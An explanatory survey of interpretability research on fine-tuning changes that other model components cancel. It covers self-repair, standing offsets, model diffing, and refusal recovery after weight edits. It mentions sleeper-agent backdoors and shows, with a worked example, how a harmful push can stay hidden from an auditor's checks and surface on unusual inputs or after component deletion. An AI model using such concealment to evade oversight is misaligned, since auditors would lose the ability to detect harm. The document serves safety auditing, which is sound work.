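# Judging whether a fine-tuning change that other components cancel is harmless

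## What is a compensated change, and what would make it harmful?

A compensated change is a change that fine-tuning makes inside a language model and that other parts of the model cancel, so the outputs stay the same on the inputs someone has checked. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, called the base model, on a smaller and more specialised body of text. The result is called the fine-tuned model. Developers fine-tune to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to teach it a field such as medicine, or to make it refuse dangerous requests.

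An auditor who compares the original and fine-tuned models may find a clear internal difference but no difference in behaviour. Dismissing the internal difference is sound if nothing could ever make it affect behaviour, but a mistake if another part of the model is cancelling its effect and that part can fail. No published study appears to have followed one such change through unfamiliar inputs, deliberate attack, further training and compression. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related cases, such as experiments that delete parts of a model or edit its weights.

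### How components add up to an output

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a list of numbers, and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Heads, MLPs and single neurons are all components, meaning parts whose output researchers can measure and alter individually.

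Components communicate through the residual stream, a running sum to which each of them adds its output and from which later ones take their input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the state after the last layer L as

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L),

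where h_0 is the representation of the input token and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. To choose the next token, the model multiplies this sum by a matrix called the unembedding. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Multiplication distributes over a sum, so each component contributes its own amount to each logit. If one component adds 3 to the logit of some token and another subtracts 3, the probability is the same as if neither had acted. The arithmetic has one complication. Transformers rescale the residual stream by its overall size before using it, so the contributions add up exactly only for a given value of that scale.

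Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers that determine how each component turns its input into its output. Some methods adjust all the weights, while LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices beside them. Either way, an altered component writes something different into the residual stream, and every later component that reads the stream may respond differently even if its own weights have not changed. A difference that an auditor measures halfway through the network is therefore the combined result of everything before that point.

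Training can produce opposing changes because the training objective depends on the output, and so on the sum. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) contains a simple formula for a related case. Experimenters add a fixed amount β to a model's activations (its internal values on a given input) during training. Let w be the pressure to fit the training targets and ρ the resistance to changing the model's own contribution. The injection then shifts that contribution by

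−β · w / (w + ρ).

When the resistance ρ is zero, the model cancels the injection completely, and when ρ equals w, it cancels half. The opposing shift remains after the experimenters stop injecting. The formula is a one-dimensional approximation, and the injection comes from outside the model, whereas in a compensated change both the change and the shift that cancels it are in the weights. This case still shows that ordinary training pressure is enough to create an opposing shift, and that the shift can outlast what it opposed.

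### Ablation and patching

Because a component's contribution can fail to show up in the total, researchers intervene on single components. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then measure how much the model's output changes.

Activation patching is the more general procedure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's output, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored output replacing the component's own. If the model now completes the sentence with "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

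The stored value can also come from another model, which lets researchers use patching to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Ablation often understates what a component did, because later components make up for the deletion, a phenomenon called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that some downstream units already oppose an upstream signal in the intact model, and that deleting the signal only removes this opposition. Opposition that is always active and proportional to the signal is called a standing offset.

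### What an auditor sees

Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, liken it to software review, where engineers check only the lines that changed since the last version. Their tool, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary of features (recurring patterns of activation) to reconstruct the activations of both models. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. Vectors of similar length indicate a shared feature, and a vector near zero for one model indicates a feature that only the other model has. When they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, between four and five thousand of a million features were specific to each model, and most of these had no obvious meaning. Crosscoders tend to miss small, rare changes because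 these hardly affect the reconstruction error that training minimizes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term that trains the crosscoder to reconstruct the difference between the two models.

A more direct approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this at the middle layer, on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of unrelated text. They translated the average difference into related words, and also magnified it and added it back to see what the fine-tuned model would write. They tried the method on 33 model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known property. An AI agent with these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of them, compared with 39% for the best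 agent that could only chat with the two models. However, the traces seem specific to narrow training data. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so finding none is weak evidence about a model with a varied training history. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a newer variant that turns activation differences into free-form descriptions, and finds it promising.

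All of these tools identify changes that might matter. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature found only in the fine-tuned model may be an old one that training has rotated to a new direction, and that finding a feature does not establish that the model uses it. Patching can show whether the model uses it on a given kind of text. Minder and colleagues computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, then replaced the fine-tuned activations' component along that direction with the base model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so later components did use the difference on those documents. Two of the three became better at predicting general text.

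The other half of the audit compares outputs. A harmful answer whose probability rises from 1.8% to 4.7% will rarely show up in a modest sample of generated text, but the increase is clear in the logits. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's at every position of a general corpus and counts which tokens rise most often. This method found words related to about a third of the biases that researchers had planted in a set of test models. It also worked better than activation differences when the training data contained unrelated text. Even this stricter comparison cannot detect a change that other components cancel exactly, because the logit difference on the corpus is zero.

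### Unread, cancelled and conditional changes

Models can produce the same outputs through different computations. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary instructions, such as "JSON", and the other to meaningless codes. Both used the requested format in at least 99.8% of new cases. Zhou then joined the early layers of the base model to the late layers of each fine-tuned model, and the reverse. The late layers depended more on their own early layers in the models trained on codes than in those trained on ordinary instructions, by 5.6 logits for one base model and 4.2 for another. The experiment concerns how layers divide up work and does not involve cancellation.

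When the internals differ and the outputs agree, there are three possible explanations, and they call for different decisions.

The change may be unread, meaning that it writes into a direction of the residual stream to which no later component responds. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. These directions exist in real models. In GPT-2, a small early language model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the unembedding passes almost nothing from about a dozen of them to the logits. Certain neurons write almost exclusively into those dimensions but still affect the output. They enlarge the residual stream, and because the model divides by that size before computing logits, every other contribution shrinks. An auditor must therefore rule out this indirect route as well as the direct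 one before calling a change unread. If the change really is unread, no input can bring it out while the weights stay fixed, but further training could still create a component that reads it.

The change may be cancelled. In this case, later components respond to it, or it reaches the logits directly, but a compensator contributes an equal and opposite amount. The location of the compensator matters. If the altered component is in layer 5 and the compensator is in layer 20, every layer in between receives the signal at full strength and could pass it on by another route. How common such arrangements are is an open question. Makelov and colleagues thought it implausible that many single MLP layers contain pairs of directions whose effects cancel. Their doubt gives an auditor a reason to demand evidence of cancellation before assuming it, but it concerns pairs within one layer of an ordinary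 trained model, so it does not directly show how often fine-tuning makes one component cancel another.

The change may be conditional, meaning that later components use it only under circumstances that the comparison did not include. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if it could steer the output but takes the same value on both prompts being studied. The best-known deliberate example of a conditional change is the sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to follow a dangerous policy when it gives 2024. An auditor who had only 2023 prompts would see matching outputs even though no component was cancelling the change.

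The categories can overlap. If a compensator works on ordinary inputs but fails on unusual ones, the change is cancelled on the ordinary inputs but conditional overall.

### A worked example

In a simple invented example, a model can respond to a dangerous request in only two ways, with a harmful answer or a refusal. Each is treated as a single token, and the refusal's logit is fixed at 0. If the harmful answer has logit z, its probability is e^z / (1 + e^z). In the base model, z = −4, so the probability of a harmful answer is 1.8%.

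Fine-tuning now changes two components. Component A adds 3s to the harmful logit, where s is the strength of some feature that A detects. Component B subtracts 3t, where t is the strength of the feature that B detects. Then

z = −4 + 3s − 3t.

A might respond to the chemistry in a request, and B to the English names of chemicals. In ordinary English prompts the two rise and fall together, so s = t, their contributions cancel, and z stays at −4. On such prompts, the base and fine-tuned models show no difference in their logits, but comparing their activations reveals A and B.

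Cancellation can fail when one feature is active without the other. For example, if someone writes the request in another language, A might still detect the chemistry while B detects nothing. Then s = 1 and t = 0, so the logit is −1 and the probability is 27%.

The cancellation can also fail when the features agree perfectly. Suppose that B cannot subtract more than 3. Such limits are natural in transformers. For example, an attention head's weights over its inputs sum to one, so attending harder stops helping once all the weight is in the right place. If ordinary inputs never push t above 1, they don't reveal the limit. But on an input with s = t = 2, A adds 6, B subtracts only 3, and the logit is again −1.

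The last failure can happen on ordinary inputs. Suppose someone trains the model further for an unrelated purpose, and B's coefficient drops from 3 to 2. Then s = t = 1 gives −4 + 3 − 2 = −3, or 4.7%.

| Situation | s | t | A adds | B subtracts | Logit | Probability of harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, ordinary input | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1.8% |
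| Features come apart | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| B reaches its limit | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| Later training weakens B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 4.7% |

A breakdown in compensation is not always dangerous, because the harm depends on which way the remaining change pushes the logit. If B responds and A does not (s = 0, t = 1), the logit falls to −7 and the model refuses even more reliably than before, perhaps including requests it should answer.

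A net effect of zero is also less reassuring when the quantities that cancel are large. In the example, a mismatch of 0.1 between s and t raises the logit by 0.3 and the probability from 1.8% to 2.4%. If A instead added 30s and B subtracted 30t, the same mismatch would raise the logit by 3 and the probability to 27%, even though the two versions look identical on ordinary inputs.

### Harmless relative to what?

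The fine-tuned model in the example is exactly as safe as its base on ordinary inputs with its present weights, and much less safe elsewhere. So the claim that the fine-tuning change is harmless is definitely true or false only once the auditor specifies a set of inputs X, a set of later weight changes U (which always includes leaving the weights alone), and a tolerance ε. The fine-tuning change is then harmless if, for every input in X and every weight change in U, the fine-tuned model's probability of a harmful answer exceeds the base model's by no more than ε.

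The base model and the model with the compensated change have to undergo the same modification, because further training may weaken refusals in any model. If refusals would have weakened as much in the base model, the compensated change did not cause the weakening.

In the example, if X contains only ordinary English prompts and U contains no modifications, the change is harmless at any tolerance. Adding the foreign-language prompt to X produces an increase of 25 percentage points, which few auditors would accept. Adding the weakening of B to U produces an increase of 2.9 points, which is acceptable at a tolerance of five points but not at a tolerance of one. The right tolerance depends on how bad the answer is and how often a user can try. Ten independent attempts yield at least one harmful answer 17% of the time if the rate per attempt is 1.8%, and 38% of the time if it is 4.7%.

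How the developer releases the model largely determines X and U. When a frozen model is behind an API, users send and receive text while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users cannot alter B, so U can be small. U must still include any changes the developer plans to make before or during deployment, such as quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. If the developer also sells fine-tuning through the API, U must include customers' training too. X has to be wide because strangers can type anything, and some of them will search for inputs that break the refusal. Filters and limits on the number of attempts can narrow X somewhat, and the developer can withdraw the model if the audit proves wrong.

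A downloadable model has no such protections. Anyone who has the weights can train them further, compress them, merge them with another model's, or delete single components, and no one can recall the copies. An auditor can't test every possible modification, so a usable claim has to set a limit, for instance any further training on up to a thousand examples. The comparison with the base model also matters more, because a determined person could train harmful answers into the base model too, and the auditor needs to know whether the fine-tuning change makes that easier. It does in the example, where deleting B, a single edit that requires no training data, raises the fine-tuned model's rate from 1.8% to 27% but doesn't change the base model's.

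## How do language models compensate, and how reliably?

Researchers first came across compensation while deleting parts of GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examines how this model finishes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", where the right answer is "Anna". Three attention heads near the end of the network, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Deleting all three shrank the gap between the logits for "Anna" and "Tom" by only 5%, although it should have removed most of it. Other heads, called backup name movers, promoted the right name instead. Heads that had been lowering the right name's logit did so less, and one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), began to raise it.

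One suspected cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that it doesn't learn to depend on any of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

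Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead used general text, up to a million tokens of it. They deleted individual heads in several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and found that the models compensated to some degree for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda start from a component's direct effect, which is the amount it adds to the logit of the correct next token without help from any later component. If nothing compensated and nothing else depended on a head, deleting it would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. They define self-repair as the departure from this:

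self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, deleting it brings that effect to roughly zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the lost effect. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, the self-repair is negative. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components work worse without the head.

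The definition covers only what reaches the final logit. A head may also supply information that later components use, and McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the compensating layer also supplied this information.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation layer

The simplest mechanism requires no component to respond at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Deleting a head changes the stream, and so changes S to a new value S′. Suppose the deletion is in the last layer, so that no other component can react. Write r for the original stream, Δh for the change in the head's output, and u for the direction that the unembedding uses for the correct token. The logit was r·u / S and is now (r + Δh)·u / S′. Subtracting the first from the second gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

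Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE = Δh·u / S is the change in the head's direct effect.

If the stream shrinks, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term amplifies the other components' contributions. Even a small change in scale matters because the whole logit is usually much larger than one head's share. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect.

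Removing the output of a head that strongly boosts the correct token tends to shrink the stream, because that output usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

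Rescaling multiplies every logit (measured relative to the average logit) by the same positive number, so it cannot turn a push towards an answer into a push away from it. In the previous section's invented example, component A raised the harmful logit from −4 to −1. A larger S would move that logit closer to zero, and returning it to −4 would take a multiplier of 4, applied to every logit. Normalisation can soften a change or mask part of it, but it's a poor candidate for cancelling a specific harmful push while leaving all other outputs unchanged.

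### Erasure that stops

Some components counteract others even when nothing has been deleted. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one, responding to it, subtracts 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If the early component is deleted, the later one has nothing to counteract, so its −0.7x disappears too. The logit falls by only 0.3x although the early component's direct effect was x, so the definition gives a self-repair of 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

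The best-understood example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that this head lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers are about to repeat from the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This role accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. In the name task, the head suppresses the name that the name movers copy. When the name movers are removed, the head has no copy to suppress, which partly offsets their loss. This head and a similar one in the next layer accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the task.

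In MLP layers, a few neurons often provide much of the compensation. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet when Rushing and Nanda deleted a head, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neuron varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. Many other neurons changed slightly, but in opposing directions that largely cancelled. An auditor who finds the neuron that offsets a change on one prompt may therefore need to look for a different one on the next.

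### Backups that step in

Backup name movers seem to work differently. McDougall and colleagues observed heads that had no large negative effect in the intact model and began to favour the right name only after the deletion. These heads had not been suppressing the name movers' output, so the change cannot be explained by that suppression stopping.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that models compensate through iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. On this view, a signal in the stream indicates that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so, and its output also indicates that the name has been copied. If that head is missing, the first signal remains and a later head responds to it. In support of this, the backup heads began copying names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual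 stream that the name movers normally receive. The backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text, so they are not active only when another head is missing. But the hypothesis does not seem to cover every kind of head, since heads that attend to the previous token, or that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text, do not appear to have backups.

McGrath and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show how the two kinds of compensation differ. Let u be an input, let x be the output of a component that normally equals u, and let the final output be y = x + f(x, u), where f is the response of the rest of the network. In a standing offset, f = −x, so the response cancels the component and y is zero whatever x is. In a recruited backup, f = 0 while x equals u, and f = u when someone sets x to zero, so y stays at u with or without the component. Deleting the component leaves the output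 unchanged in both cases, so you cannot tell them apart by deletion alone.

A standing offset can hide something that fine-tuning added, such as a new push towards harmful answers, while a recruited backup can hide something that fine-tuning removed. Suppose fine-tuning weakens a component that promotes refusal, and another component takes over. Both the base model and the fine-tuned model refuse ordinary dangerous requests, but the fine-tuned model may comply with any request that the backup fails to detect.

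### Averages and single inputs

Repair is usually incomplete. McGrath and colleagues found that, for every attention layer past the thirteenth, the response to deleting the layer was smaller on average than the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that on general text, deleting a head still caused a small but noticeable change in the logit, even after repair. The near-complete repair in the name task came from one kind of sentence in one model. So a close match between two models on a narrow set of prompts may overstate how well compensation works elsewhere.

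Repair varies far more from token to token than the averages suggest. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of several heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads looked well repaired on average, but on some tokens the repair was much smaller than the head's direct effect, and on others it was larger, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. Another head had substantial direct effects, but their size had no clear relation to how much the logit changed when the head was removed.

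Errors in opposite directions can average to zero and still cause harm. In an invented example, a compensator overshoots by 2 logits on half of all dangerous requests and falls short by 2 on the other half, so its average error is zero. If the base model's logit for a harmful answer is −4, the fine-tuned model's is −6 on the first half and −2 on the second. These logits correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 11.9%, which average about 6%, compared with 1.8% in the base model. An auditor who reports only the mean logit difference would miss this threefold increase in the average probability of a harmful answer.

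### The dose law

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes much of the apparent repair to standing offsets. Its main experiments use four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judges whether statements are true or false, and every true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carry 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

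Instead of deleting a core neuron, the experimenters change its activation by a chosen amount. Let a be its activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast Δ = a′ − a, they set the activation to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2.

The number λ is the dose. At λ = +1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0, it sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it takes the value it would have on the partner statement. In a made-up example where the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, a(λ) = 4 + 2λ for the true statement.

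Ordinary deletions also correspond to values of λ, though the experimenter does not choose them. Setting the invented neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which is further from normal than swapping in the partner's value. Replacing an activation with its average corresponds to a different λ for every pair of prompts. In GPT-2 small, this method pushed one name mover outside the range between its two natural values on 40% of pairs, and another on only 8%. Two experiments described as removing a component may therefore have disturbed it by very different amounts.

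At each dose, the experimenters measured how much some later unit (a neuron, or a single direction in the output of a head or MLP) contributed to the verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin in favour of the right answer fell. Call this contribution E. It is positive if the unit supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the results lie close to a straight line:

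E = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a standing offset, which the paper calls a counterweight, and a unit with a positive slope is a relay that passes on the core's signal. The term "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the core, and it can differ between true and false statements.

For example, one neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an intercept and a slope of about −0.4 on true statements. The line gives a contribution of −0.8 when the core is normal, −0.4 at the midpoint and zero when the core has its partner's value. The measured contributions at the two ends were −0.77 and +0.02. The neuron already pushed against the right answer before anyone changed the core, and it pushed less as the core's signal weakened.

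Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. The experimenters had picked units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so this ratio does not describe the network as a whole. At doses of +½ and −½, which they had not used to fit the lines, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the average contributions, depending on the model.

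This rules out a single sharp switch at a dose common to all prompts, but it does not prove that the response is exactly linear. The new doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would predict well, and adding a quadratic term cut the squared error to about a sixth. Each point also averages roughly 480 to 600 pairs of statements, so the average could rise smoothly even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Better evidence for standing offsets is that many of the units already opposed the right answer in the undisturbed model.

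Most units' responses stopped following their lines outside the natural range and levelled off as the experimenters pushed the core further. The Mistral neuron's line predicts a contribution of 2.4 at λ = −7, but the measured value was 1.4, slightly less than at λ = −5. Only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines beyond λ = −1.

For a compensated change, such a limit could matter more than how well the offset fits on ordinary inputs. In the previous section's example, component B failed this way when an unusual input made the signal too strong for it. The experiments suggest that real offsets can fail like this too, but they don't test it directly. They moved the core past its value on the opposite kind of statement, but never above its normal value on the statement the model was given. They also set the activation by hand, so they don't show whether real text could push it that far.

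### Noisy process or fixed coefficient?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* traces self-repair to coefficients fixed in the weights. The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect their conclusions.

| | Rushing and Nanda | *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (main experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | General text | Matched true and false statements |
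| Part disturbed | One attention head | One or two neurons central to the verdict |
| Intervention | Replace its output with its output on unrelated text | Move its activation a set distance towards the partner's value |
| Results compared | Individual tokens as well as averages | Averages over hundreds of pairs |
| Role of normalisation | About 30% of a head's direct effect | At most 4.5% of the change in a unit's contribution |

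Some of the noise may come from the intervention. Substituting output from random text delivers a random dose, so repair would vary between trials even if the coefficient were perfectly fixed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* derives this from its law but does not rerun the experiments on general text to measure how much of the variation it explains. Both accounts could also be true for a simpler reason. The coefficient links one particular signal to one particular unit, but general text contains many signals, and Rushing and Nanda found that different neurons compensate on different prompts. Each link could therefore be steady while the total repair is erratic. The total is what matters to an auditor, who usually has to make a claim about varied inputs.

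The 30% and 4.5% figures for normalisation measure different things. Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe their 30% as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect. They used only the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest and capped each percentage between 0 and 100. Because rescaling often outweighed the direct effect, they note that the figure could partly mean complete repair on 30% of tokens and little on the others. They treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. The 4.5% is the largest share of a unit's contribution that rescaling could explain among three selected units, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. At doses within the natural range, the largest share was 0.6%.

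The interventions also affect the size of the residual stream differently. Deleting a component aligned with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, which triggers the repair by rescaling. Swapping in the opposite value removes one signal and inserts another, so the stream may shrink, stay the same or grow. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* accepts that rescaling really occurs in deletions and says that its own low figure does not apply to them. Neither number applies to fine-tuning, which can add to the stream or take away from it, so the auditor would have to measure S in both models.

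A narrower dispute is whether the backup name movers are already active before the name movers are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* repeats its experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small and finds that seven of the ten heads within reach follow the law, all with negative slopes. Five of those seven are backup name movers, so the paper describes their apparent recruitment as the release of an opposition that was already present. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the backups as dormant until the name movers are gone.

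The sizes of the slopes are consistent with both views. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, has a slope of −0.89, while the five backups have slopes from about −0.02 to −0.13, and two other backups have no reliable slope. The experiment also disturbed only two of the three name movers, and it made them favour the other name instead of removing their output, so a head that responds only when no name mover is active would not have changed. The paper says it cannot rule out units that are normally inactive and switch on after a deletion. Standing offsets are well established for the copy suppressor and for the true/false task, but an auditor should not assume that every compensator is already active in the intact model.

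### From deletion to fine-tuning

The evidence for the dose law comes mainly from one task, with the answer read at a single token, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* leaves longer generated answers for future work. None of these studies fine-tunes a model to see what compensates for the change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* provides the closest evidence by comparing the four instruction-tuned models with their base models. The main compensating units responded to the core in both versions, so instruction tuning did not create them. But it did make two neurons in Llama that had barely opposed the verdict oppose it clearly.

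Instruction tuning also strengthened the verdict much more than the opposition to it. In Mistral, the total effect on the verdict grew about sevenfold. When the experimenters disturbed the core, the compensating units restored about a quarter of the lost verdict in the base model but only 8% to 11% in the tuned one. Gemma and Qwen changed in the same direction. Existing compensating units evidently do not automatically grow to match what fine-tuning strengthens.

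In the deletion experiments, one part of the network is disturbed while the weights stay fixed, so any compensation comes from mechanisms the network already had. Fine-tuning can adjust a component and its compensator together, so it could produce a much closer cancellation than was usual in these experiments, but the training objective would enforce that cancellation only on text like the training data. If two models differ internally but their logits agree almost exactly over a wide range of text, ordinary self-repair is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

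## Does fine-tuning leave changes in place that other parts cancel?

Fine-tuning can bring back a behaviour while barely altering the weight change that suppressed it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to suppress a behaviour. They trained the edited models on ordinary data, then checked whether the behaviour had returned and how much the edit had changed. Their study is the closest direct evidence on changes that other parts of a model cancel.

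They made two kinds of edit, each acting on a direction in the residual stream that tracks a behaviour. One weakened or removed what the attention and MLP layers write along a refusal direction, so the models stopped declining harmful requests. The other amplified a brevity direction, so the models gave shorter answers. Both edits permanently changed the weights, though later training could in principle reverse them.

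Some of the edited models then went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The training data were 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of its answers are refusals, which would be roughly 260 examples. Other copies went through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

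| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then reinforcement learning | Original, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
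| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much but not all of the lost refusal. The fairest comparison is with the unedited models after the same training, which refused 94% of requests. By that comparison, the gap between edited and unedited models shrank from 84 percentage points to 33. The same training raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate to 79%, so the edited SOLAR seems to have recovered completely only when compared with the original version before this training.

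Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used different data, and the reinforcement learning had fewer steps and a learning rate ten times lower. The table therefore does not show that only supervised fine-tuning restores refusal. Glass and colleagues think the edit's effect fades when the training data counteract it, since OpenOrca directly rewards some refusals. They did not vary the number of refusals in the data, so this explanation is untested.

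The brevity edit fits it only partly. The edit cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and the average was 69 after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after reinforcement learning. The three Llama models' answers stayed short under both kinds of training. SOLAR's answers went back up from 72 tokens to 128 after supervised fine-tuning, although few training examples opposed brevity. Glass and colleagues report the length of unedited models' answers only after reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning may make SOLAR wordier whether or not it has been edited.

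### How much of the edit came back?

To see whether training had undone the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices could write along the edited direction. Let d be that direction and W a weight matrix. The length of the vector dᵀW, written ‖dᵀW‖, measures this strength. The recovery ratio is

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

The recovery ratio is 0 if the strength is still where the edit left it and 1 if it is back to its original value. Over 20 runs (five models, two edits and two kinds of training), the mean ratio was 0.004 and no run reached 0.02. In the runs where supervised fine-tuning followed the refusal edit, the edit lost 69% of its effect on behaviour, but the ratio averaged 0.01.

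The ratio compares lengths, so it can rise even if the new weights look nothing like the lost ones. Suppose dᵀW was originally (3, 4), with length 5, and the edit set it to (0, 0). If training then moves it to (0.08, −0.06), the length is 0.1 and the ratio is 0.02. But the new vector is at right angles to the original, so training has restored none of the original pattern.

A second measure avoids this problem. With E for the change that the edit made to the weights and U for the change that training made afterwards, the reversal fraction is

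−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two changes entry by entry and adds up the results. It equals 1 if training exactly undoes the edit. The largest value in any run was 0.79%, and the mean was 0.09%. Training did affect the edited direction, changing the weights along it 2.9 times as much as along a random direction. In the runs that removed the refusal direction completely, however, the new weights were nearly at right angles to the original ones, with a mean cosine of 0.071 (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction).

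Behavioural recovery did not correlate significantly with the recovery ratio (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only 20 runs the 95% confidence interval for r is about −0.24 to 0.61. The run with the largest reversal fraction, SOLAR with the refusal edit and supervised fine-tuning, also had the most complete recovery of refusal. The difference in size is more convincing, because undoing less than 1% of an edit does not by itself explain the loss of 69% of its effect.

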